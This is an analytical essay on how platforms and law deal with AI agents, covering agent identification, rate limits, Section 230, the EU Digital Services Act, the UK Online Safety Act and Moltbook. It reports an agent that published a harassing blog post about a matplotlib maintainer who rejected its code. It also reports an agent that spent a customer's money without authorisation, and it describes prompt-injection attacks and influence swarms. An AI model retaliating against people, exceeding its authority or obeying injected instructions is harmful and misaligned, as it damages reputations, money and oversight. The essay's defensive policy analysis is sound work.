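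No method in the table proves that the agent behaves well. If Maria's agent writes that a two-week-old grinder has lasted a year, its signature and session are still valid. They also remain valid if the agent follows instructions hidden in a listing, provided those instructions stay within its scopes. If Maria has approved purchases and a hidden instruction adds two more grinders to the basket, the order looks authorised. Identification gives the marketplace somebody to complain to and something to cut off after harm has occurred, and it may make a developer more careful beforehand. But a marketplace that admits only identified agents still has to monitor what they do.

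Cutting off access can also take time because Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key. If a thief steals the developer's private key, the developer can only remove the matching public key from its website and wait for other sites to refresh their copies. The sample key file in Meunier and Major lets sites keep a copy for 86,400 seconds, or one day. A marketplace that refreshed its copy just before the developer removed the key could go on accepting the thief's requests for almost a day.

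### Proposals for agent IDs

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes IDs that would carry more information than any of these methods. Each running instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, would have its own ID. People dealing with the instance could use the ID to look up facts such as who supplies the system, whether anyone has certified it as safe, and what incidents it has been involved in. A marketplace could then refuse one misbehaving instance without shutting out every customer of the same developer. But someone would have to keep the incident record accurate, and the developer, who knows the most, has a reason to leave incidents out.

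*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, focuses on permission. It extends OAuth and its companion standard for identity, OpenID Connect, with three linked credentials: one for the user, one for the agent, and one recording what the user has authorised the agent to do. If Maria used two agents on the same marketplace, the marketplace could tell which one bought the grinder and what she had authorised each to do.

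*AIP* (2026), a draft that one individual submitted to the IETF, addresses a gap in ordinary OAuth credentials, which have a field for the person concerned but no proper place for an autonomous agent. The draft would give the agent its own identity, which others could revoke if an attacker took over the agent. It does not try to prevent prompt injection, but fast revocation would limit how long a hijacked agent could keep acting. Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, so its publication there does not mean that the IETF supports it.

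The US government has mostly left this work to industry while trying to steer it. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to promote industry-led standards and open protocols and support research on agents' security and identity. That month NIST's cybersecurity centre also sought comments on a concept paper for a possible demonstration project. It asked how organisations should identify agents, limit their authority, record their actions and reduce the harm from prompt injection, and listed OAuth and OpenID Connect among the standards that might help.

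The paper focused on agents that organisations use within their own systems. A bank that runs its own agents can issue their credentials and inspect their logs, but a marketplace dealing with Maria's agent can do neither. NIST's eventual advice may therefore help developers more than platforms. It would also be voluntary, though regulators and courts sometimes use NIST's guidance to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

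### A rate limit in numbers

Rate limits can work even if an agent doesn't identify itself, because a platform can count an account's requests without knowing whether an agent is sending them. A common design is the token bucket. Each account has a bucket that holds up to a fixed number of tokens, which are units of allowance unrelated to session tokens, and refills at a steady rate. Every page load uses one token. When the bucket is empty, the platform refuses the request, usually with the standard "too many requests" error code.

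Suppose the marketplace gives each account a bucket of 30 tokens that refills at one token a second. Maria, shopping by hand, opens a page every five seconds. Her bucket is always full before the next click, so she never notices the limit. Her agent wants to compare 100 grinders and requests ten pages a second. It empties the bucket after about three seconds and 33 pages. From then on it gets one page a second, so the 100 pages take 70 seconds instead of ten. The delay hardly bothers Maria, and the limit spares the marketplace a sudden surge of requests.

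In general, a bucket that holds *B* tokens and refills at *r* tokens a second allows at most *B* + *rt* requests in *t* seconds. Over an eight-hour night, or 28,800 seconds, the same account could therefore still load 28,830 pages. A marketplace that wants to prevent this can add a second, slower bucket, perhaps one that holds 500 tokens and refills at 500 a day. The agent could then load at most about 667 pages overnight, which is enough to watch the price of a grinder but not to copy the catalogue.

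A platform can also set different limits for different actions. A search that strains the database might use five tokens, and posting a review might draw on a separate bucket that refills once a day. Setting these numbers is as much a policy decision as a technical one, which is why Warner's bill would require a platform to publish the thresholds above which it charges agents.

### Whose requests to count

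If the marketplace allows each account one review a day, the seller who runs 200 agent accounts to praise his own grinder can post 200 a day without breaking the limit. His accounts can also load 200 pages a second between them while each stays within the page-load limit. Tightening that limit doesn't help much, because halving it makes Maria's agent half as useful, while the seller can open another 200 accounts.

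A limit per user would stop the seller, because all 200 accounts would share it. But the marketplace would have to know that the accounts belong to the same person. It could look for shared payment cards, phone numbers or delivery addresses, but a determined seller can vary these and an honest family may share all of them. It could also require proof of personhood, a check that a human stands behind an account. Delegated sign-in does not solve the problem, because it connects an agent to an account and the seller controls all 200.

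The third option is a limit for each agent provider, meaning the developer whose agent makes the requests. Signed requests make this possible because the marketplace can apply one limit to each web address that publishes keys. If the seller runs all 200 accounts through one developer's agent, they share a limit with Maria and everyone else who uses that agent. Suppose the developer's customers may post a total of 2,000 reviews a day. The seller can still post his 200, and on a busy day they will keep some honest customers from posting. The shared limit gives the developer a reason to find and remove him, and the developer has the logs to do it. This would work better with a company that watches its customers closely than with a cloud service that runs whatever they upload.

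Provider limits may also be unfair if they are the same for every developer. A cap that suits a five-person company would severely restrict Muse, which has millions of users, so the marketplace probably has to raise the cap as a developer's user numbers grow. But if it measures those numbers by counting accounts, fake accounts will raise the cap that is meant to limit their combined activity.

The marketplace could instead tie its limit on reviews to something that costs money, for example by allowing one review per purchase. At $80 a grinder, the seller would have to buy 200 of his own grinders for $16,000. If the marketplace keeps a 15% commission, he gets the rest back as the seller, so the fake reviews cost him $2,400 before postage. That might deter a small seller, though perhaps not one with a large advertising budget.

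A marketplace can combine these limits by giving each account a small request allowance within a larger one for its agent's developer. Developers it doesn't know can share a modest allowance until they have a record. This works well for Maria's agent and for any developer that wants a good reputation. But the seller would stop signing his requests and run his agents in ordinary browsers, so the marketplace would again have to rely on counting accounts and network addresses.

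## The view that the operator answers and the platform acts on notice

The seller who runs 200 accounts to praise his own grinder chose the agents, told them what to write and could stop them at any time. On this view, he should answer for the reviews. The marketplace did none of those things, so it owes the public a working complaints procedure and prompt removal of anything it learns is illegal.

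Supporters worry that platforms would host less if they were liable from the moment of posting. A marketplace earns almost nothing from one review, but a defamed seller might claim thousands of dollars over it, so the marketplace's safest course would be to refuse harsh reviews, or all reviews by agents. Supporters also worry about surveillance, because a platform that had to find harmful posts before anyone complained would have to examine everyone's posts.

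### Section 230, element by element

American law puts the first half of this view into effect through Section 230, the common name for the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. Its liability shield applies when a case meets three conditions.

1. The defendant provides or uses an "interactive computer service", a term broad enough to include any site that gives many users access to a server. Social networks, marketplaces and app stores all qualify.
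2. The claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information. A defamation claim over a review does this. A claim that the marketplace broke its own promise of a refund does not.
3. Another "information content provider" supplied the information. The statute defines this as "any person or entity" responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing it.

A separate clause protects a platform that removes objectionable material in good faith, so a marketplace that deletes an agent's review usually faces little legal risk from the operator. Besides copyright and federal crimes, the exceptions cover communications privacy and some sex-trafficking claims.

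American law mostly lacks the second half of the view, removal on notice. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), anonymous messages advertised T-shirts mocking the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. He complained, and sued AOL for responding too slowly. The court held that holding a platform liable for failing to remove a post after a complaint still treats it as the post's publisher. It feared that such liability would lead platforms to delete whatever drew a complaint. Holmes's *Section 230*, an overview for Congress, calls the case influential.

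Section 230 has since become more expensive for platforms to rely on. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that it is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon (2026), in *section 230*, object that the law's main value lay in ending bad cases early. Meta can afford a longer case, but a small forum may prefer to delete the disputed post.

### Who provides an agent's post

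An agent has no legal personality, so it is doubtful whether it counts as a "person or entity". This may not matter much, because the definition includes anyone partly responsible for the information. Maria dictated the remarks and asked for a review, and the developer built the software that expanded them, so either could be the other provider. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’*, says X has its strongest claim to protection when a user posts a picture they made with an outside AI tool. A review by an outsider's agent is a similar case.

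If the agent went far beyond its instructions, a claimant could still argue that the shield doesn't apply, because nobody asked for the defamatory sentence and so no other person provided it. That would expose a platform to more liability because the operator did less, even though the platform behaved no differently. A court could avoid this result by relying on the words "in part", since someone who sets up an agent to post unsupervised bears some responsibility for its posts.

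The same words make it harder for an operator to escape liability. Section 230 protects users as well as platforms, so Maria might argue that the developer's model wrote the false sentence and she only passed it on. But she told the agent to write and post a review, which probably makes her one of its creators.

A platform can lose its Section 230 defence when its own AI helps write the content. A federal judge in California ruled on two cases about fraudulent Facebook adverts for Chinese penny stocks on 24 March 2026. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that Meta's advertising tool had generated some of the false text and images, and the judge rejected Meta's Section 230 defence at that stage. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's algorithms had spread the adverts, and the judge held that Section 230 protected Meta. Goldman (2026) reports in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply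 to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that the judge dismissed *Bouck* too in June, because federal securities law barred the claims. The March ruling in *Bouck* therefore shows how one judge would apply Section 230 when a platform's AI helps create an advert, but it did not lead to Meta being held liable.

In the earlier *Roommates.com* case, the Ninth Circuit refused to protect a website for making users answer discriminatory questions, but protected it for what users wrote in an open comment box. Suppose Maria drafts a review saying that the grinder is loud, and the marketplace's button for improving reviews adds that it caught fire. The marketplace probably helped create the claim about the fire, but not the remark about the noise. An interface that lets agents post any text is closer to the comment box.

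The distinction is awkward for Meta because its own software, Muse, could invent a defamatory claim and post it on Facebook. Meta would have a stronger defence if one of OpenAI's Dots had posted the same words.

### Europe's conditional exemption

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to putting the whole view into law, because its hosting exemption depends on what the platform knows and how promptly it acts. In a claim for damages, a platform counts as knowing about illegal content if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. The Act sets no fixed deadline for removal. The exemption does not apply to content from users who act under the platform's authority or control, so a marketplace could hardly rely on it for posts by its own agent.

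The Act also bars EU countries from imposing a general duty on platforms to monitor content or look for illegal activity. Platforms may still look voluntarily, and they do not lose the exemption just because they search in good faith. Courts can order the removal of particular content. In 2019, under an earlier version of the ban, the EU's Court of Justice allowed Austrian courts to make Facebook remove copies of a post insulting a politician, along with posts of equivalent meaning, provided Facebook did not have to assess each one independently. An agent can reword a post a hundred times in a few minutes, so the effectiveness of such an order now depends largely on how much rewording software can recognise.

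In *Russmedia* (December 2025), the Court of Justice narrowed the hosting exemption where personal data is involved. A user of a Romanian marketplace had posted an advert that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The marketplace removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The court held that, before publishing adverts, the marketplace was required by data protection law to identify those containing sensitive data and check who was placing them, and that the hosting exemption did not excuse it from doing so. The ruling is a serious problem for the view that prompt removal is enough.

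Under the Digital Services Act, a complainant must explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location and confirm that they are complaining in good faith. They must also supply a name and email address, unless they are reporting child sexual abuse. The notice gives the platform knowledge only if a diligent reader could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. If Maria's agent writes that the seller deals in stolen goods, the seller's notice may fail this test, because the marketplace cannot tell whether the accusation is true.

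The platform must tell the complainant what it decided. If it removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, it must give the affected user a statement of reasons covering the facts, the law or contract term it relied on, any use of automation and the ways to appeal. Either side then has at least six months to complain to the platform, which cannot leave the decision to software alone. They can also go to a certified outside body, though its decisions are not binding. Most small platforms are exempt from the appeal rules.

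These rights belong to a "recipient of the service", which the Act defines as a natural or legal person. An agent is neither, so the operator is entitled to receive reasons and appeal. In practice the platform writes to the account's contact address. If the agent posted through Maria's account, she will probably see the message, but if the agent has its own account and mailbox, it may be the only reader and might respond by posting the review again. Platforms could reduce this risk by requiring a separate human contact for every automated account.

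An operator can also use agents to appeal. The seller could contest 200 removals in a minute, while the marketplace needs people to supervise its answers. The Act lets a platform, after a warning, stop processing complaints from someone who frequently sends manifestly unfounded ones. But the marketplace would first have to work out that the same man is behind all 200 complaints.

### Forty-eight hours for intimate images

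Copyright law has long given American platforms a reason to remove material on notice. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, requires removal of intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including AI-made fakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The request must be signed, must identify the image and must state in good faith that its publication was not consensual. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the duty. A marketplace that mainly sells goods may not be covered.

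The deadline applies no matter who ran the agent, so a victim does not have to find the operator first. But the Act does not entitle the person who posted the image to a statement of reasons or an appeal. Deleting is also the safer choice for a platform, because it risks a penalty if it misses the deadline, while the Act protects it if it removes a lawful image in good faith. An agent can also alter each picture slightly, and the victim may then have to send a new request for every version.

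### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style site on which agents post and humans watch, opened in January 2026. It grew out of OpenClaw, software that lets people run agents on their own computers. Under Moltbook's *Terms of Service* (2026), "AI agents are responsible for the content they post", but human owners had to monitor and manage them. Since nobody can collect damages from an agent, it was unclear who would be liable for a harmful post. Owners claimed agents by signing in with an X account, and each account could claim only one agent.

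Within weeks the security company Wiz showed that this connection was unreliable. Fortune (2026) reported that Gal Nagli of Wiz had obtained credentials that let him pose as any agent on the site, and that he could edit any post. He also gained access to owners' email addresses and agents' private messages, then helped Moltbook fix the flaws. The site listed more than 1.6 million agents, but Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 94 agents. Either most agents had no proper owner on record or the limit of one per account was not working.

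Meta agreed to buy Moltbook on 10 March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). In an internal post quoted by TechRound, Meta executive Vishal Shah valued Moltbook's registry, "where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". That description was generous, because Wiz had gained access to the database the month before.

Moltbook issued new terms within days. One clause, written in capitals, makes users "solely responsible" for their agents' actions and omissions (Shapiro, 2026, *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*). It applies "whether they act autonomously or otherwise" (AIChief, *Moltbook's New AI Rules*). Moltbook also cancelled every agent's API key, the credential agents used to post. To get a new one, owners had to pass a human verification check and accept the terms, according to a post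 on X that Tsai reproduces.

The clause binds only the people who accept it. If an agent on Moltbook defames Maria, she has no contract with the agent's owner, so she must prove her claim against the owner under ordinary law. Section 230, rather than the clause, would protect Meta from a claim by her. The clause is more useful to Meta when it wants to expel an owner or recover costs from one.

Holding owners solely responsible would also have been unfair in early February, when a stranger could post as anybody's agent. A platform that does this has to keep owners' credentials safe.

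### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. The agent used its own account on GitHub, where programmers share and discuss code. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer matplotlib maintainer, rejected the change. The project requires human involvement in new contributions, and he had set this task aside for beginners.

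The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of "gatekeeping". The post contained factual errors that Shambaugh attributes to AI. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. Shambaugh analysed GitHub's activity records in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and found that the agent published the post eight hours into 59 hours of continuous work. The agent later posted an apology but left the attack up.

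The operator came forward anonymously about a week later and called the project a social experiment. The agent had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine, and the operator switched between models from several companies. Its instructions included "Don't stand down". The operator usually sent it messages of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want", and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the complaints, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running until six days after the attack. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human pretended to be an agent.

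GitHub hosted the agent's blog as well as its account, as the address preserved by the Longterm Wiki shows. It could have removed the post under its rules against harassment or closed the account, and Section 230 would probably have protected either decision. American law did not require it to do anything. European law might not have required action either, because calling someone prejudiced is usually lawful opinion and GitHub could not easily check the agent's claims about Shambaugh's motives. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. The agent stopped when its operator shut it down and deleted its virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026).

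The agent had disputed that its operator was responsible, arguing in a GitHub comment that a boss can dismiss a subordinate who misbehaves, while an operator can do little except add an instruction. Deleting the server largely refuted this argument.

### Removing a post, an account, a credential or an operator

People use "takedown" for measures that differ a good deal in what they stop.

| What the platform removes | What stops | What can continue |
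|---|---|---|
| A post | Readers no longer see it there | The agent can post it again in other words |
| An account | All activity under that name, harmless or not | The operator can open another account |
| A credential, such as an API key or session token | The agent's access through that credential | Existing posts stay up, and the owner can keep using the account |
| An operator | Every account the platform can connect to that person | The agent can keep running on other platforms |

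If Maria's agent writes one false sentence, removing the review is enough. If an attacker has taken over her agent, the marketplace should revoke its credential. The marketplace has to ban the seller with 200 accounts, rather than close individual accounts, because he can replace any one of them in minutes. Moltbook's reset used credentials to stop every agent at once until a human vouched for it. This was drastic for honest owners, but it reconnected agents to people, which deleting posts could not do.

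A platform can expel an operator but usually cannot switch off the agent, which may run on the operator's own computer or on a rented server. Deleting an account can also destroy the evidence a victim needs. GitHub could have hidden the attack from the public and kept a copy. That would have limited the harm to Shambaugh's reputation, but it would also have denied him the public record he wanted.

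### When the operator cannot be found or cannot pay

While Shambaugh was dealing with the agent, the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about him containing quotations that AI had invented. The site withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh sees this as accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame. He saw no such accountability for the agent, and he wants laws on AI identification, operator liability and traceable ownership that platforms must enforce.

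Under the GitHub terms in force since 27 April 2026, a human must set up any account that software runs, and the account's owner is "ultimately responsible" for what the software does. But a free account needs only a valid email address, and giving a real name is optional, so the owner may be hard to identify. A victim in the United States can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order GitHub to hand over its records. Courts generally want some evidence of defamation first, to protect anonymous speakers. The victim may spend thousands of dollars on this process and find only that the operator used a disposable email address.

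Even an operator whose identity is known may not be liable. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for a machine, or for a human agent, depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions someone took. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, argue that an agent's autonomy can therefore shield everyone from liability, because the agent cannot be sued and the user's instruction may be too general to prove fault. They want courts to infer human fault from how the agent works, including the goals it pursues, what it can predict and its safety measures. On that approach, the matplotlib operator looks careless, because they gave an agent a combative character and a blog and checked nothing before it was published.

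Sometimes the operator is the one harmed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) cites a report that an experimental OpenAI agent, itself named Operator, spent a customer's money without authorisation after a safeguard failed. OpenAI was better placed than the customer to prevent this, so making the customer bear the loss would give the wrong party a reason to be careful.

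An operator who is at fault may have no money. Mukherjee and Chang note that Roman law let slaves trade with a fund called the *peculium*. Creditors could recover from the master up to the value of the fund, or in full if he had ordered the transaction. A platform could adapt this idea by taking a refundable deposit for each automated account. At $50 an account, the seller would deposit $10,000 for his 200 accounts, and the platform could pay small claims from it without learning his name. But a deposit that a hobbyist could afford would not come close to compensating someone for a ruined reputation.

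The view is weakest when an anonymous operator abroad runs a freely available model on a home computer. No AI company can cut off the model, and a court order may never reach the operator. The victim can still ask platforms to remove the posts, but has to find and report each copy while the agent keeps writing more.

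## The view that large platforms must look for harm from agents

Suppose a property company wants to build on a town's only park. It runs 3,000 agents in the town's groups on a large social network, where they chat for months about bins and football. When the planning application opens for comment, each agent says in its own words that the park is muddy and the town needs homes. Nobody reports the posts, because each one looks like a neighbour's opinion. If somebody did report one, a moderator would leave it up because it is lawful. Together the posts persuade residents that most of the town wants the houses, and complaints about individual posts can't correct that impression.

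Supporters of this view conclude that the network has to look for such campaigns itself, because it can compare all 3,000 accounts, which no resident can do. It also chose the features the agents exploit, such as free accounts and a feed that promotes whatever attracts replies. It should therefore assess the risk in advance and change its design to reduce it.

Relying on notice also gives companies a reason not to look for harm. Reed and colleagues observe that a company can plausibly claim ignorance if it monitors little, whereas close monitoring produces evidence against it. A duty to look reduces this incentive by making ignorance a weaker defense.

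### Campaigns run by agents

Schroeder, Kunst and colleagues describe the threat in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in Science in January 2026. They define a swarm as a group of AI-run accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they say, and adjust to people's reactions. Older botnets were often easy to detect because they posted the same sentence from a thousand accounts, which a swarm doesn't have to do. They worry most about false consensus, as in the park example. Their article warns about what current tools make possible and doesn't count swarms already in operation.

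AI agents may need very little instruction to coordinate. Orlando, Luceri and colleagues simulated influence campaigns in a social network made up of AI agents. Campaigning agents that were told only which others shared their goal coordinated almost as closely as agents that discussed and voted on a strategy. But the audience was simulated too, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether real people would have believed the campaigns.

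Agents can also act alike when nobody intends it. Reed and colleagues, writing mainly about financial markets, warn that agents built on similar models may converge on the same strategy without collaborating. On a marketplace, 50,000 personal agents might all decide that the same grinder is the best under $100 and buy the seller's entire stock in an hour, with no culprit to report.

The EU's AI Act does little to address harm from agents at its source. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act gives relatively little attention to people who misuse agents maliciously. A voluntary code sets much higher expectations for developers of the most capable models, but someone planning a swarm of agents can use a freely available model instead.

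### What Articles 34 and 35 require

The Digital Services Act applies this view to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires them to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that arise from their design or from how people use them. These risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, civic discourse, public health and children. The agents' posts about the park are lawful but could still count as a risk to civic discourse. It is less clear that a campaign in one town is "systemic", a word the Act does not define.

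As worded in Prighter's *Article 34*, the assessment must cover intentional manipulation of the platform, "including by inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service". This covers agents built by others, since it doesn't matter who built the software. It fits Maria's agent poorly if the agent makes a mistake, because nobody meant to manipulate anything. But Article 34's general reference to how people use the service probably covers mistakes on a large scale.

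A platform must also assess these risks before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. An official interface for agents on a marketplace with 45 million users arguably qualifies, because it changes who can act there and how fast.

Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks the platform has found. These can include changes to the design, the terms of service, the moderation or the recommender system, which chooses what each user sees. The platform must give particular consideration to fundamental rights, and it doesn't have to eliminate every risk.

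For a large marketplace, part of an assessment of outside agents might look like this.

| Feature | How agents could exploit it | Possible measure | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings | One seller's 200 accounts praise his grinder | Count only reviews that follow a purchase | Share of ratings the marketplace later removes as fake |
| Search ranking | Agents click on a listing to push it up | Ignore clicks from accounts that act in step | How far rankings move when it ignores them |
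| Private messages | Agents send scam links to thousands of buyers | Cap messages to strangers | Scam reports per million messages |
| Agent interface | Text hidden in a listing redirects visiting agents | Scan listings for instructions aimed at agents | Results of tests with planted instructions |

The assessment would also estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. Without the last column, a platform could report that it "invests in detection" and no one would know whether the detection works.

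### What platforms and the Commission have done about bots

The published assessments contain little on this point. The Electronic Frontier Foundation counted eight pages on elections and civic discourse in TikTok's report. *Civic Discourse and Electoral Processes in the Risk Assessment and Mitigation Measures* (Reich and Calabrese, 2025) reviews the first assessments by Meta, Google, TikTok and X. Liberties' review of the second round, *From First to Second Iteration*, still called for indicators that would let outsiders verify whether the platforms' measures work.

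Independent auditors must check each platform's compliance every year, though the platform pays them. The EU's board of national regulators also publishes an annual report on systemic risks, which is meant to identify good practice. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the first such report, finds that the board did not do this and declined to judge whether platforms were complying. A platform that wants to know which measures against bots work best will learn little from the board's report.

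The main test of the phrase "automated exploitation" is a case against TikTok. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a little-known candidate, won the first round of Romania's presidential election after a surge of support on the app. Romania's intelligence services alleged that about 25,000 TikTok accounts had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them dated from 2016 and had barely posted since. The constitutional court annulled the result.

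The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024. According to SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024), the case covers TikTok's policies on political adverts and the risk that coordinated or automated accounts had manipulated its recommender system. DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) reports that the Commission was still asking TikTok for evidence in October 2026. TikTok says it removed six covert networks aimed at Romanians in 2024, which shows that it was looking but not how much it missed.

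In *TikTok and the Romanian elections*, Albert (2024) contrasted the slow analysis of systemic risks with the rushed response to a crisis. An annual assessment poorly suits a campaign that lasts two weeks, but it can make a platform prepare the tools and staff it will need when one starts.

Most of the Commission's action on platform design in 2026 has concerned how platforms' own software affects people. It issued preliminary findings against TikTok in February over infinite scroll and other addictive features, and again in November over feeds that keep showing users similar, possibly harmful videos. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the November findings rest on both Article 34 and Article 35.

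A case against Meta is more closely related to agents. On 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users of Facebook and Instagram from scam adverts. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta did not put in place or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that scammers had created to post adverts in bulk, often automatically. Meta had identified the risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged through four annual assessments. The Commission suggests that Meta verify advertisers, exchange warnings with banks and make it easier to report many adverts at once.

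Meta can still contest the findings, but a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. If the Commission confirms its view, platforms will know that describing automated abuse every year is not enough. But verifying the 3,000 agents in the town's groups would be harder and more intrusive than verifying advertisers, because the agents pay nothing and so give Meta no card or bank account to trace.

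The Commission's €120 million fine against X in December 2025 also related to fake accounts. One ground was that anyone could buy X's blue "verified" tick without meaningful identity checks. For that ground, the Commission relied on a ban on deceptive design rather than on Articles 34 and 35. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reported that the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026.

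### Bots as users in British law

Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* addresses outside bots directly. Under section 55(4)(b), a bot or other automated tool counts as a user of a service if it meets two conditions:

- its functions include interacting with user-generated content
- the service's provider does not control it, and nobody controls it on the provider's behalf.

Maria's agent meets both when it reads sellers' listings and posts a review. A neighbouring clause would cover the review anyway, because content that a user produces with software counts as hers. Reed and colleagues ask whether the Act reaches a public relations agent that decides for itself what to post about a company. Section 55 seems to answer most of this, since the agent is a user in its own right. It is less clear what happens if the agent prompts the platform's own AI to write the post.

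Because the agent counts as a user, the platform's duties cover its posts. The platform must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to prevent the most serious kinds from reaching people, and remove illegal posts quickly once it knows of them. Being a user doesn't give the agent a right to stay. The Act exempts reviews of the provider's own content, which leaves an odd gap for shopping. The Act covers a review of a grinder from an independent seller, but probably not a review of one that the marketplace sells itself.

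Many offences depend on what someone intended, and a bot has no intent in the legal sense. Section 192 therefore requires providers to consider the state of mind of the person who may be assumed to control the bot, or of the actual controller if the provider knows who that is. A platform can treat an agent's post as fraud without first finding the operator.

The British duties are narrower than the EU's for lawful posts. Foreign interference is one of the Act's priority offences, so a platform must act against a swarm that a hostile state runs to deceive voters. The property company's campaign would probably fall outside the Act, because its agents express lawful opinions for a domestic business.

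The regulator Ofcom told companies in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) that it would regulate AI-generated posts "in exactly the same way as human-generated content". If a site lets users build chatbots for others to talk to, the chatbots' output is also user-generated content. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

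Ofcom's best-known AI case, opened against X in January 2026, concerns sexual images made with Grok, the platform's own tool. According to Reed and colleagues, Ofcom could examine how X dealt with illegal images on the social network, but not how the standalone Grok service created them. An outside agent would raise a similar problem, because Ofcom could question the platform about the agent's posts but couldn't enforce the same duties against the agent's developer. Reed and colleagues also say that many companies' first risk assessments left out important information about governance and didn't make clear who was responsible for them. Companies that haven't decided who is responsible for the assessment are unlikely to have assessed the risks from agents well.

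### How a platform finds coordinated accounts

A platform usually combines several weak signals, one of which is timing. A single account posting at four in the morning means little, but hundreds of accounts that start posting again in the same week after years of silence are suspicious. An operator can tell agents not to post at night and to wait a random time before replying, but it is harder to hide that they all began posting about the same park when its planning application opened.

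Shared devices and network addresses used to be good evidence that one person controlled many accounts, since a seller running 200 accounts often used the same few machines. Personal agents weaken that evidence. The agent Muse runs on Meta's cloud machines, so a million honest customers may appear to share a handful of computers, while the seller can rent home internet connections to make his 200 accounts look unrelated.

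The connections between accounts are more promising. Suppose a marketplace has a million listings and two shoppers each review 20 of them at random. On average, they will have 20 × 20 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.0004, reviewed listings in common. If the seller has eight products and each of his accounts praises all of them, any two of those accounts share eight. Real shoppers favour popular goods, so the marketplace has to allow for popularity, but sharing eight obscure listings is still very hard to explain by chance. The seller can hide the pattern by having each account review only one of his products, but he then needs eight times as many accounts to give every product the same amount of praise.

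The content of reviews is becoming a less reliable sign of a coordinated campaign. The seller's agents can write 200 different reviews, while thousands of honest people who dictate "a bit loud, grinds fine" to the same agent may get nearly identical paragraphs. A platform that treats similar wording as proof of a campaign would punish these people for using the same software.

The platform can match its response to the strength of the evidence. It can start by adding friction, such as a phone check or a day's delay before a new account's posts appear. A phone check takes Maria a minute but takes the seller 200 times as long. The platform can then reduce the accounts' reach. A marketplace might leave doubtful reviews visible but exclude them from the star rating, and a social network might stop recommending the posts about the park. Suspension makes sense once several independent signals agree.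 Acting on the whole group at once also gives the operator less chance to learn which accounts the platform has spotted.

### Agents that talk to other agents

The same reasoning applies to a platform that lets agents read and answer each other without moderation, as Moltbook did. The platform decides whether agents can message strangers, how many others see each post, and whether a human has to approve anything. Supporters argue that these are design choices, and that a company that makes them owes a duty of care to people the choices could foreseeably harm.

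Prompt injection shows why the platform's design matters. Suppose a post contains a hidden instruction telling agents to repost it and reveal their users' home addresses. If *n* other agents read each copy and a fraction *p* of them obey, each compromised agent compromises *np* more on average. With 50 readers and 3% obeying, *np* is 1.5, and in the tenth round the post compromises about 58 agents. If the platform shows each post to only 20 agents, *np* falls to 0.6 and the spread soon dies out. The operators behave the same way in both cases, and only the platform controls how many agents read each post.

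EU regulators already reason this way about people. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in February that platforms are responsible under the Digital Services Act for how they affect the people who use them. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts judge operators by their agents' safety measures. A court that did so could assess a platform's limits on contact between agents in much the same way.

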